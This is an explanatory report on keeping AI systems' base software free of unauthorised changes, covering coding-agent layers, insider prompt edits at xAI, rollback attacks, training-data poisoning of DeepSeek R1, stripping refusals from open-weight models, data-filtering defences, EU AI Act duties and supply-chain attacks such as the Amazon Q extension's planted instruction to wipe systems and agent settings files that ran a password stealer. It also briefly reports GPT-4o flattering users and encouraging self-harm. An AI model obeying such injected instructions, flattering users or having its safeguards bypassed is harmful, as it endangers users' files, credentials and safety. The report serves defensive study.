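# Preventing third parties from modifying the base software of AI systems

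## What the base software is and what counts as an unauthorised change

The base software of an AI system is everything underlying its visible behaviour that someone can change without a request from the user. It includes the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), the program that runs the model, the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything, and the filters that screen inputs and outputs. It also includes the libraries, operating system and firmware that underlie any program. Many changes to the base software don't affect the system's everyday answers, so users may not notice them.

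Security engineers treat this as a problem of integrity, one of their field's three traditional goals alongside confidentiality and availability. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report aimed at the American government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define it as keeping AI systems free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". They argue that integrity has received the least attention of the three. Companies lose revenue during outages, so they have a commercial reason to protect availability, and the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for preventing the theft of weights, but nobody has produced an equivalent for tampering. They also explain why a model is harder to guard than an ordinary program. Reviewers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but they can't find a malicious change to a model this way because its behaviour comes from training rather than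 from instructions written by developers.

Banerjee and Aarne focus on the model and the infrastructure that trains and runs it. A finished product also has other parts, each with its own set of people who can change it. Below, "layer" means one part of the base software, considered in terms of who can change it.

### The layers of a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic. A programmer gives it a task, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code until the task is done. Anthropic calls Claude Code the "harness" for the model inside it, Claude. The harness is the client and runs on the programmer's own machine, while the model runs in a data centre belonging to Anthropic or to a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

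The firmware is the lowest layer of the laptop's half. It is the code in the machine's chips that runs first when the power comes on. On most recent laptops, it can block an operating system from starting if its loader lacks a valid signature, a safeguard that manufacturers call secure boot. The laptop's manufacturer writes and updates the firmware.

The operating system controls which files each program may open and whether it may reach the network. Apple, Microsoft or a Linux distributor can change it, as can anyone with administrator rights on the machine. Its safeguards are important for an agent that runs commands by itself. According to the network security company Cato Networks, administrators can have Claude Code isolate its shell commands at the operating-system level, limiting where those commands can write and which internet domains they can contact.

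The base software also includes the runtime, the program that executes another program's code. Claude Code's runtime is Bun, which is included in the client. The security firm Security Arsenal found Bun's version number in the text of the installed program. The client also includes libraries. Bun and these libraries are dependencies, software written by others that the product includes or runs on. Their developers write the changes, and Anthropic decides which version to ship. A runtime contains few safeguards, but it executes every check in the client, so an altered runtime could skip a permission check even if the check's code was unchanged.

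The client contains the safeguards that the programmer notices, especially the request for permission before a risky command. Changes to it are frequent and normally come from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the standard installation checks for updates at startup and periodically afterwards, downloads them in the background and switches to the new version at the next start. Users who installed the client through a Linux package manager upgrade it manually. The customer's administrators can also deploy what Anthropic calls managed settings, which override user and project settings, except in a few cases where a stricter lower-level value still applies.

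The vendor (the organisation that releases the AI system under its own name) or its cloud provider administers the servers across the network, which have their own firmware and operating system. On top of these, a serving program loads the weights and computes a reply to each request. It can also include account checks, usage limits and logs, which customers cannot access or change, and the engineers who run the service change it. Separate filters, often small models themselves, block certain requests or replies, and the vendor adjusts them as new kinds of misuse appear. The weights also contain safeguards, because the model learns in training to refuse some requests. The vendor changes these refusals by training the model further.

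The last part of the base software is the standing instructions, or system prompt. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines them as predefined input that guides a model's behaviour, often by setting its tone and rules. They can forbid a topic or require a confirmation, and anyone with permission to edit them can quickly change how the whole system behaves, without a training run. In a coding agent, they pass partly through the user's laptop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the client as the layer that manages the context the model sees, so a person who alters the client can change the instructions that reach the model without touching the weights or filters on the servers.

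A safeguard works only while everything beneath it is intact. Someone who controls the operating system can rewrite the client, including every permission check it performs. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* describes centrally delivered settings as a client-side control and warns that users with administrator access on unmanaged devices can modify the Claude Code program. Where the customer manages the devices, Anthropic recommends deploying the settings through the operating system, which can protect the file from the user. Tampering with the client does not change the servers, and even a fully compromised laptop gives an attacker no access to the model weights.

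### Who made the change, and who could allow it

All these layers change in the normal course of business. The worrying changes are the unauthorised ones, made without permission from anyone entitled to give it. The vendor gives permission for changes to the hosted layers, and either the vendor or the customer can give it for changes to the copy on a laptop. A third party is anyone who is neither the vendor nor someone the vendor or the customer has authorised to make the change. An engineer who is authorised to make one change is therefore a third party if they make another without permission.

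A customer who alters the client on a laptop they own is not a third party, and the change is authorised even if the vendor dislikes it. Anthropic allows some changes of this kind. On macOS and Linux, a user may replace the program's launcher with their own script, and the updater leaves the script in place. If an employer owns the laptop, the employer is the customer, and a worker who edits the managed settings to remove a restriction does so as a third party. Owning a laptop gives nobody rights over the vendor's servers. Adapting a system can also bring duties, since the UK government counts anyone who adapts an AI system as a developer under its voluntary code.

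A volunteer who maintains a library has the right to change the library, but not the AI system that includes it. The vendor authorises a change to the system when it adopts a particular version of the library, so the maintainer is a third party to the product. Authorisation is less clear when the vendor's build process fetches the newest version automatically. The vendor has probably given standing permission for routine updates, but that permission can't reasonably cover a backdoor that the maintainer has hidden in the code, because nobody at the vendor agreed to one. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act uses "third party" differently, to mean any outside supplier of components, including one with a contract.

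A dependency can also be sold. The buyer gets the project, its name and the accounts that publish it, but vendors' trust in the previous maintainers does not transfer to the buyer. A buyer other than the vendor is a third party to the product, as the volunteers were. If the vendor buys the dependency, it is no longer third-party software.

The employee is the hardest case, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a real example. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users of the social network X. In a statement on X, which VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)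 also quotes the company as saying that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

xAI did not name a culprit, and VentureBeat found the explanation far from precise. Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee, and the remedy points the same way, since xAI promised checks to stop its own employees from editing the prompt without review. It had happened before, too. In February 2025, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved prompt change that made Grok briefly censor sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

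The vendor is the organisation acting under its own rules. An employee who bypasses those rules acts without the vendor's permission, and so is a third party to that change despite being an insider. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats to AI integrity, alongside nation-states. A lock against outsiders would not have helped in the Grok case, because the safeguard that failed was the requirement that a second person approve the change.

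One weakness of the case as evidence is that "unauthorised" is xAI's own description of what its staff did, and outsiders cannot test it without knowing who was entitled to approve a prompt change and whether anyone did. The UK code recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts, which would settle the matter for anyone allowed to read it. Cheddar reported that xAI had promised a partial step towards openness, publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could review each change. xAI also promised to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

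### What an attacker gains

People who tamper with base software mostly want to remove a safeguard or restore an earlier state in which it was missing or weaker.

Banerjee and Aarne give an example of removal. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone and without access to the developer's computers, placed malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text planted a weakness that let users bypass the model's refusals.

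Restoring an earlier version takes less ingenuity. Suppose a release of a coding agent has a flaw that lets commands escape their restrictions, and the vendor then fixes it. Someone with a few minutes at a user's laptop could reinstall the flawed release (Anthropic's installer, for example, accepts a specific version number). The reinstalled program is genuine but lacks the fix. Security engineers call this a rollback attack.

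Old code can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2025, Grok posted replies with Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok's developers traced the behaviour to their own update in an upstream code path, then removed what they called "deprecated code". The update still counts as authorised, because authorisation depends only on whether whoever made the change was entitled to make it.

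### Changing the software and feeding it hostile text

An attacker can also manipulate an AI system through its input, without changing its software. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a sentence in a project's documentation telling a coding agent to upload the user's passwords. Even if the agent complies, its weights, client and standing instructions stay the same. Comparing every file with the original would reveal no difference, and a new session that never opens that document would behave normally. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, similarly distinguish poisoning, which manipulates training data to plant a backdoor in the model, from adversarial attacks, which only manipulate the inputs.

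The same sentence in a public repository can lead to either attack. If an agent reads it while working, that is prompt injection. If a developer collects it as training data, it can end up in the weights and so change the base software, as happened with DeepSeek R1. Prompt injection can also change the software if the agent can write files. For example, a hostile document might cause a coding agent to edit its own settings file or the launcher that starts it, which is an unauthorised modification. A workable test is to remove the hostile text and restart the system. If the behaviour persists, something in the software or its stored data has changed.

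The defences therefore differ. Careful control over updates does not protect against a poisoned document, and a model that reliably ignored hostile text would still be vulnerable to anyone who could replace its client.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's hash. Anthropic publishes 256-bit SHA-256 hashes for Claude Code. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. There are 2^256 possible values, roughly 10^77, so nobody can find a second file with a given hash by trial and error. A match therefore proves that a file is identical to the one used to compute the published hash, but not who computed that hash or whether the file is safe. An attacker who can replace both the file on a download server and the hash beside it will pass the check. Claude Code releases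 before version 2.1.89 have this limitation because Anthropic published their hashes without a signature. A hash is still much better evidence than a detail inside the program, such as the Bun version number that Security Arsenal suggests defenders check, because a careful forger would copy that detail.

To make a digital signature, software hashes the file and combines the hash with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. For each release, Anthropic signs one list containing the hash of every version of the program, so a single signature covers them all. The macOS and Windows programs also have their own signatures, while Linux users rely on the signed list or the package manager's check.

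Signature checks have several limits. The verification tool reports a good signature if it matches any public key the user has imported, and a forger can create a key that carries Anthropic's name. Anthropic therefore tells users to compare the key's fingerprint, a short hash of the key, with the one in its documentation. A signature also does not prove that the code is harmless, and attackers have gotten malicious releases signed through a vendor's genuine process. It does not prove that the release is the latest, so a rollback attack passes the check. Checking a file does not show what the machine is running at that moment.

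### The legal duty in the EU

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" when the attempt works "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes on a list or is a safety component in certain regulated products. A general coding agent is not on that list as such.

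The duty is broader than a ban on unauthorised changes to base software. The paragraph covers hostile inputs, which can change outputs without changing the software, as well as the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The duty may be narrower for insiders. An employee with valid credentials who skips a review has arguably exploited a weakness in the organisation, and it is unclear whether a court would call that a system vulnerability.

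Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties for systems with the listed purposes were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged and sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and 2 August 2028 for those covered through product legislation. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

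The amended Act also restates that a high-risk system counts as meeting its Article 15 cybersecurity requirements if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for products with digital elements, and meets the conditions in Article 12 of that law.

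## Placing safeguards when outsiders hold a copy of the software or the model

The first decision about a safeguard is which machine will enforce it. Anyone with a copy of a program can remove a check from it and run the rest, so a check inside the client works only on users who leave the client unmodified. The vendor can enforce a check on all users by running it on its own servers, because every request must pass through those servers to get an answer and users cannot edit them. Signing the client does not solve this problem, because signatures help users detect a client that is not genuine, and users who modified the client themselves already know that.

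### A coding agent with an altered client

Altered versions of AI clients circulate, so a vendor should assume that some of its traffic comes from them. Even if whoever runs the client controls everything it does, the model's trained refusals survive, because the weights stay in the data centre and the client only sends text there. The vendor's server-side filters still screen every request and reply. Account limits also hold, provided the server looks up the account's allowance itself instead of relying on a figure from the client.

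An altered client can bypass the permission prompt, because the client both displays the question and acts on the answer. It can also skip any isolation that the client sets up for its own shell commands, and ignore managed settings, which work only if the client reads and applies them. It can drop the instructions that the client normally adds to the conversation, which can change the model's behaviour. For example, if a model declines to touch a production database only because its instructions forbid it, that safeguard is lost with the instructions, whereas a refusal that comes from training remains. A vendor that needs an instruction to reach the model every time can have the server add it after the request arrives. An altered client cannot prevent that, though it can still send text that conflicts with the instruction.

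Some checks cannot move to the server. The agent's commands run on the user's machine, and the server has only the text of the proposed command and a later message reporting its output, neither of which proves that a person approved the command. The permission prompt mainly protects users from the agent's mistakes, so a user who removes it from their own copy mostly risks their own files. The risk is worse when a third party disables the prompt and passes the client on, because the people who use that client rely on a prompt that no longer works. The server's safeguards, which exist largely to stop misuse by users, give them little help.

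Safeguards that must hold against a user who wants to get round them are best kept on the server, while those that protect a cooperative user from accidents can stay in the client. Server-side safeguards apply to every user but can still be bypassed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that easy jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards) have defeated filters on hosted models. A bad change made centrally also affects more users. For example, the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt affected users across X because the prompt was held on xAI's side.

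The same reach lets a vendor repair its mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the vendor of a hosted service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. It gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. After the release, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everybody.

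### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta does with Llama and Google with Gemma. Users can then run the whole system themselves, without going through the developer's server. Filters supplied alongside the weights are useful to users who want them, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. The remaining protection is whatever the weights themselves contain, and the user holds those too.

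Trained refusals are a weak safeguard. Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training on selected examples, shapes how the model uses that knowledge and teaches it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that describes what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

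A later change to the weights can undo safety training and return the model to roughly its earlier state, much as a rollback attack returns a program to a release that lacks a fix. This takes relatively little computation because the model already learned the dangerous material in pretraining. Adding an ability that the model never had would take suitable training material and more computation.

In a May 2026 test, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions on topics that the original had refused to discuss. Google told the Financial Times that this is a known problem for all open models.

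One newspaper's trial on one model shows only that this can happen. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, searching 40 configurations for each pairing to find the most damaging one. It scored the results from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests, and counted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack, including five versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened (parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights). The models kept most of their general ability but lost their refusals, as the wrapper account predicts.

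A model's refusals can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless fine-tuning, such as a company might do on its own documents, weakened a model's safeguards. A customer who adapts a downloaded model should therefore retest its refusals.

### Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

Researchers have tried for years to make finished models resist tampering. They have developed "unlearning" methods, which try to erase a subject from a model after pretraining, and methods that expose the model to simulated attacks during training. These defences have a poor record. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but independent testers have broken the best defences within several hundred updates to the weights.

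The more promising idea is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, so that removing a model's safeguards exposes no dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest open test of this approach on language models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A keyword search picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats, and a small classifier model then judged those documents. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had picked out, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

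The filtered models did badly on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly broke the defences added after training.

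Four groups have since tried to refine or replace whole-document filtering, all with smaller models. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, so that a useful article with one medical passage loses only that passage. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model. For document filtering, the figure was one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

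In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that nobody can label a whole training set correctly. They reserved part of the network for the unwanted subject, let the labelled material change only that part, and set it to zero at the end of training. What the model learned from relevant text that the labelling had missed tended to end up in the same part. They tested this on a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Hostile fine-tuning needed 92 million tokens to undo the removal, against 13 million for a standard unlearning method. Strict document filtering also took 92 million tokens to undo, but the new method copes better with bad labels and keeps more of the neighbouring knowledge, though it requires about 6 per cent more computation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*,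 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a related method for models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run produces versions with and without a given ability, so a vendor could host the full version for customers it trusts and publish the reduced one.

In the most recent of these experiments, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. The researchers removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker then needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

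| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, an attacker needed twenty times as many tokens against suppression as against document filtering. Suppression caused little loss on general text and a moderate loss on biology, the most closely related subject. The trend with size is encouraging, but Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and heavier token filtering for the last row, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data.

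The same objection applies to the whole line of work. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard for less than $100 of computing. They tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, by training models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Performance on viral proteins dropped, more so in the larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Further training on the missing protein families restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even at the largest size. They trained each model only once and measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

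The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) claims that a capability a model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user." This is therefore true only in a narrow sense, because a user can still teach the model that capability. The protection then depends on how hard the training material is to get. O'Brien and colleagues hope it will be hard, noting that the harmless substitute material and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. For proteins this hope is weak, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Nobody has yet measured how much effort it would take to assemble a dangerous collection of text, or how well a model would learn from a poor one.

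Filtering also does not stop a model from using facts that somebody supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the relevant passage came with the question. A defence added after training blocked this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood hostile fine-tuning and supplied passages together. They add that a person who can find the passage gains little from having a model repeat it. Filtering seems to work for technical knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any training data. The method is also easy to get wrong. Casper and colleagues mention a study in which one version of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

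In the FT's report, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a separate concern that a model without the dangerous knowledge might be too naive to notice malicious intent. Rathi and Radford's results partly address this. After refusal training, their token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and also refused many harmless requests. The filtered models could tell medicine from everything else but struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could probably train such a model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to refuse only the dangerous parts of it.

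Filtering training data is less useful for coding agents than it is in biology. A model has to understand how a security hole works to repair it, and Casper and colleagues list hacking and defence among the abilities that nobody yet knows how to separate by choosing the data. A vendor worried about misuse of its coding model therefore has to rely on controlling access, which it can no longer do once it publishes the weights.

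### The case for publishing weights

Still, there is a strong argument for publishing model weights. Almost no university can afford to train a leading model, and outsiders can study the inside of a model only if they have its weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time, and every hardening experiment above depended on researchers having full access to a model. Publication also spreads power beyond a few companies. It helps customers protect integrity in particular, because a model on their own machines does not change unless somebody on their side changes it.

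The main objection to releasing model weights is that the release cannot be undone. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update in 2025, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or ban anyone who abuses them, and a flaw discovered after release stays in every existing copy. The open supply chain also gives third parties more places to tamper. A published model often passes through several rounds of modification by different people before it reaches a user, and any of them could plant a backdoor. A user who downloads the original can compare its hash with the developer's. The original developer has no hash for a modified version, so the user has to trust whoever made the last change.

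Defenders of openness can fairly argue that a single vendor gains little time by withholding its model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, so an ability that one company keeps on its servers will probably soon be available from another without restrictions. The argument is weaker against all vendors withholding their models, since open models catch up only because somebody publishes them.

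Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to what a given model can do once its refusals are removed. If it still could not seriously help someone cause a disaster, the benefits of publishing it clearly outweigh the risks. If it could, trained refusals offer no reassurance and filtering offers only modest reassurance. A developer can test this before release by attacking its own model, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests with hostile fine-tuning. A person close to Meta told the FT that the company assesses its open models before release and holds back any that it judges "catastrophic" unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

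Developers can also release a model in stages, giving a small group access first and monitoring the results. Some technical methods offer a middle ground between open release and keeping the model private, but none is ready for the largest models. A developer can keep some of the network's layers on its own servers, but this slows every reply, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. It can tie the model to particular secure hardware, which excludes users without that hardware. Or it can publish the model in encrypted form and keep the only means of preparing inputs for it, but so far this works only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

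### When a modifier becomes a "provider" in the EU

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the party that puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, and providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and keep them secure. The Act does not say when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties, but the European Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. Under the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a modifier counts as the provider only after making a "significant change" to how general or capable the model is, or to its systemic risk.

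The Commission expects a significant change when a modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into training the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original figure use a fallback threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as one-third of 10^23 arithmetic operations, or one-third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their own modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

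The Commission's FAQ presents the one-third threshold as the specific condition under which a modifier becomes a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), however, reads the guidelines as making it an "indicative criterion" and not the only one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) also describes a case-by-case assessment, with a presumption above one-third. On that reading, a modification above the threshold almost automatically makes the modifier a provider, and a smaller one might still do so for other reasons.

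The difference decides the most important case here, the removal of refusals from a downloaded model. If the FT's ten minutes ran on a machine doing 10^14 operations a second, which is generous for ordinary equipment, the removal would have used 6 × 10^16 operations, about half a million times below even the lower fallback. Much heavier attacks would also fall below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' hostile fine-tuning used about 300 million tokens on a model that had trained on 550 billion, or roughly 0.06 per cent, and would have needed to be some 600 times larger to reach one-third. A threshold in units of computation measures how much computation someone has added to a model, and removing a safeguard adds very little.

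The broader wording might still cover the removal of refusals. Removing them does not make a model more general or, if the wrapper account is right, more capable, so the remaining question is whether it increases systemic risk. A model that will now explain what it used to refuse seems riskier, which favours treating the modifier as a provider. But any competent assessment of an open-weight model should arguably have assumed that someone would strip the refusals, in which case the original provider had already accounted for the added risk. It is unclear which view the Commission would take, though its FAQ points towards not treating the modifier as a provider.

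If the modifier is not a provider, Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the altered model unless the modifier markets it under its own name. The original provider may not know about the change, so Orrick advises providers to demand reports, audits and indemnities from licensees. Those terms suit a commercial contract, but a provider keeps the Act's exemptions for open-source models only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines permit reasonable safety terms in such a licence but do not specify exactly which ones.

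Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose to fix the test by pairing the computing threshold with a review of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. In principle, their test would cover the removal of refusals. It would still be hard to enforce against thousands of small modifiers, many of them anonymous or outside the EU. For similar reasons, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that regulators will have to require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by limiting which changes others can make. They would impose duties directly on modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. If the weights are published, the original developer can act effectively only before release.

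The Act's rules for complete AI systems, unlike its rules for models, do not depend on computation. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a firm that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has changed no weights. An altered coding client usually falls outside both sets of rules, because altering it does not modify a model and a general coding agent is not on the high-risk list.

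## Protecting the build and release of updates

A third party who wants to change base software on many machines has good reason to target the release path, the steps and credentials by which code becomes an update. Altering the vendor's next release affects everyone who installs it, while altering one copy of a client affects only the people who use that copy. Clients such as Claude Code update themselves in the background, so most users install a release without deciding to.

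An update usually passes through five stages. Developers keep the source code in a repository, often on GitHub, which records each change (a commit) and its author. An automated build service runs a script called a workflow, which downloads the dependencies and builds the finished file. Another job signs the file. A publishing job uploads it to a download server or to a package registry, a public library of software such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The user's updater or package manager downloads, checks and installs the file.

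To insert a change before publication, an outsider needs write access to the repository, control of a dependency, or a way to run code in the build. To skip those stages, the outsider needs the publishing credential, usually a token, which is a long string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. After publication, the outsider has to get a forged file to the user, and a signature check will catch it unless the outsider also has the signing key.

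### Changing the source

Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q, is available as an extension for the code editor VS Code. In July 2025, a stranger added an instruction to the extension's public repository for the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. According to TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*, the stranger got in through a GitHub token in the settings of Amazon's build service. The token had more permissions than it should have, including enough to reach the release process. Version 1.84 was released with the instruction on 17 July and stayed available until 19 July.

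The attack altered the extension but not the model behind it. Amazon said the command contained a syntax error and would have failed. A person who claimed to have written it said they had disabled it on purpose, to expose lax security. Amazon's staff found the command by inspecting the code, but a spokesperson did not say how it had escaped notice for days. A scanner that looks for malicious code could easily miss such a change, because the harmful part can be an English sentence. David Strauss of the web company Pantheon told TechTarget that developers of AI products should be cautious about merging even changes that contain no code.

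In May and June 2026 attackers twice used a contributor's access to plant malicious code in durabletask, a Microsoft library. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that on 19 May they used the contributor's credentials to upload three poisoned versions of the library to PyPI. On 5 June a commit under the same account added five files to its GitHub repository. Four were settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code, and the fifth was a program that stole passwords and keys. Opening the folder in any of these tools except Cursor started the program. The Cursor file instead contained an instruction for the agent to run it. The commit had a false 2020 date and a marker that kept the project's automatic checks from running.

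Hours later GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Accounts differ on how many of them an attacker had changed. The CyberWire's *Shai-Hulud variant compromises dozens of open-source Microsoft packages* reports 73 or more altered packages, and The Hacker News (2026) also wrote of 73 compromised projects. Kurmi, who checked every repository on the list, documents a single malicious commit. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had removed repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", had restored some after review, and had notified a small number of customers. The figure of 73 is therefore reliable only as a count of the repositories GitHub disabled. One of them contained the official step for deploying programs to Microsoft's cloud, so every workflow that used it stopped working.

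The contributor's account may have stayed open to the attackers because nobody replaced all of its credentials after May. Kurmi says it is also possible that the worm infected the contributor again, or that the attackers used someone else's token and faked the contributor's name. Attackers can also exploit access that people no longer need. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* describes an October 2026 campaign in which attackers took over the account of a former maintainer of an Uber project, who still had write access, and pushed a credential-stealing workflow directly to the main branch.

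Outsiders can sometimes tamper with a release without an account that has write access. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project through a pull request. The developer-tools project AsyncAPI had a workflow that ran code from these proposals with the project's own privileges. Microsoft (2026) found that an attacker used this workflow to steal a token belonging to the project's bot, then pushed commits to branches from which the regular release workflow automatically published them.

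### Poisoning what the build downloads

Axios is a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. In March 2026, attackers took over its maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. According to The Hacker News (2026), these versions pulled in a new dependency that installed a backdoor, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that on 31 March a workflow for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran the compromised version 1.14.1 of Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies applications, including the ChatGPT desktop app and the coding agent Codex, as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, mainly because of the order of events in the workflow, but replaced it anyway.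 It found no changes to its published software, and the exposure was limited to Mac applications.

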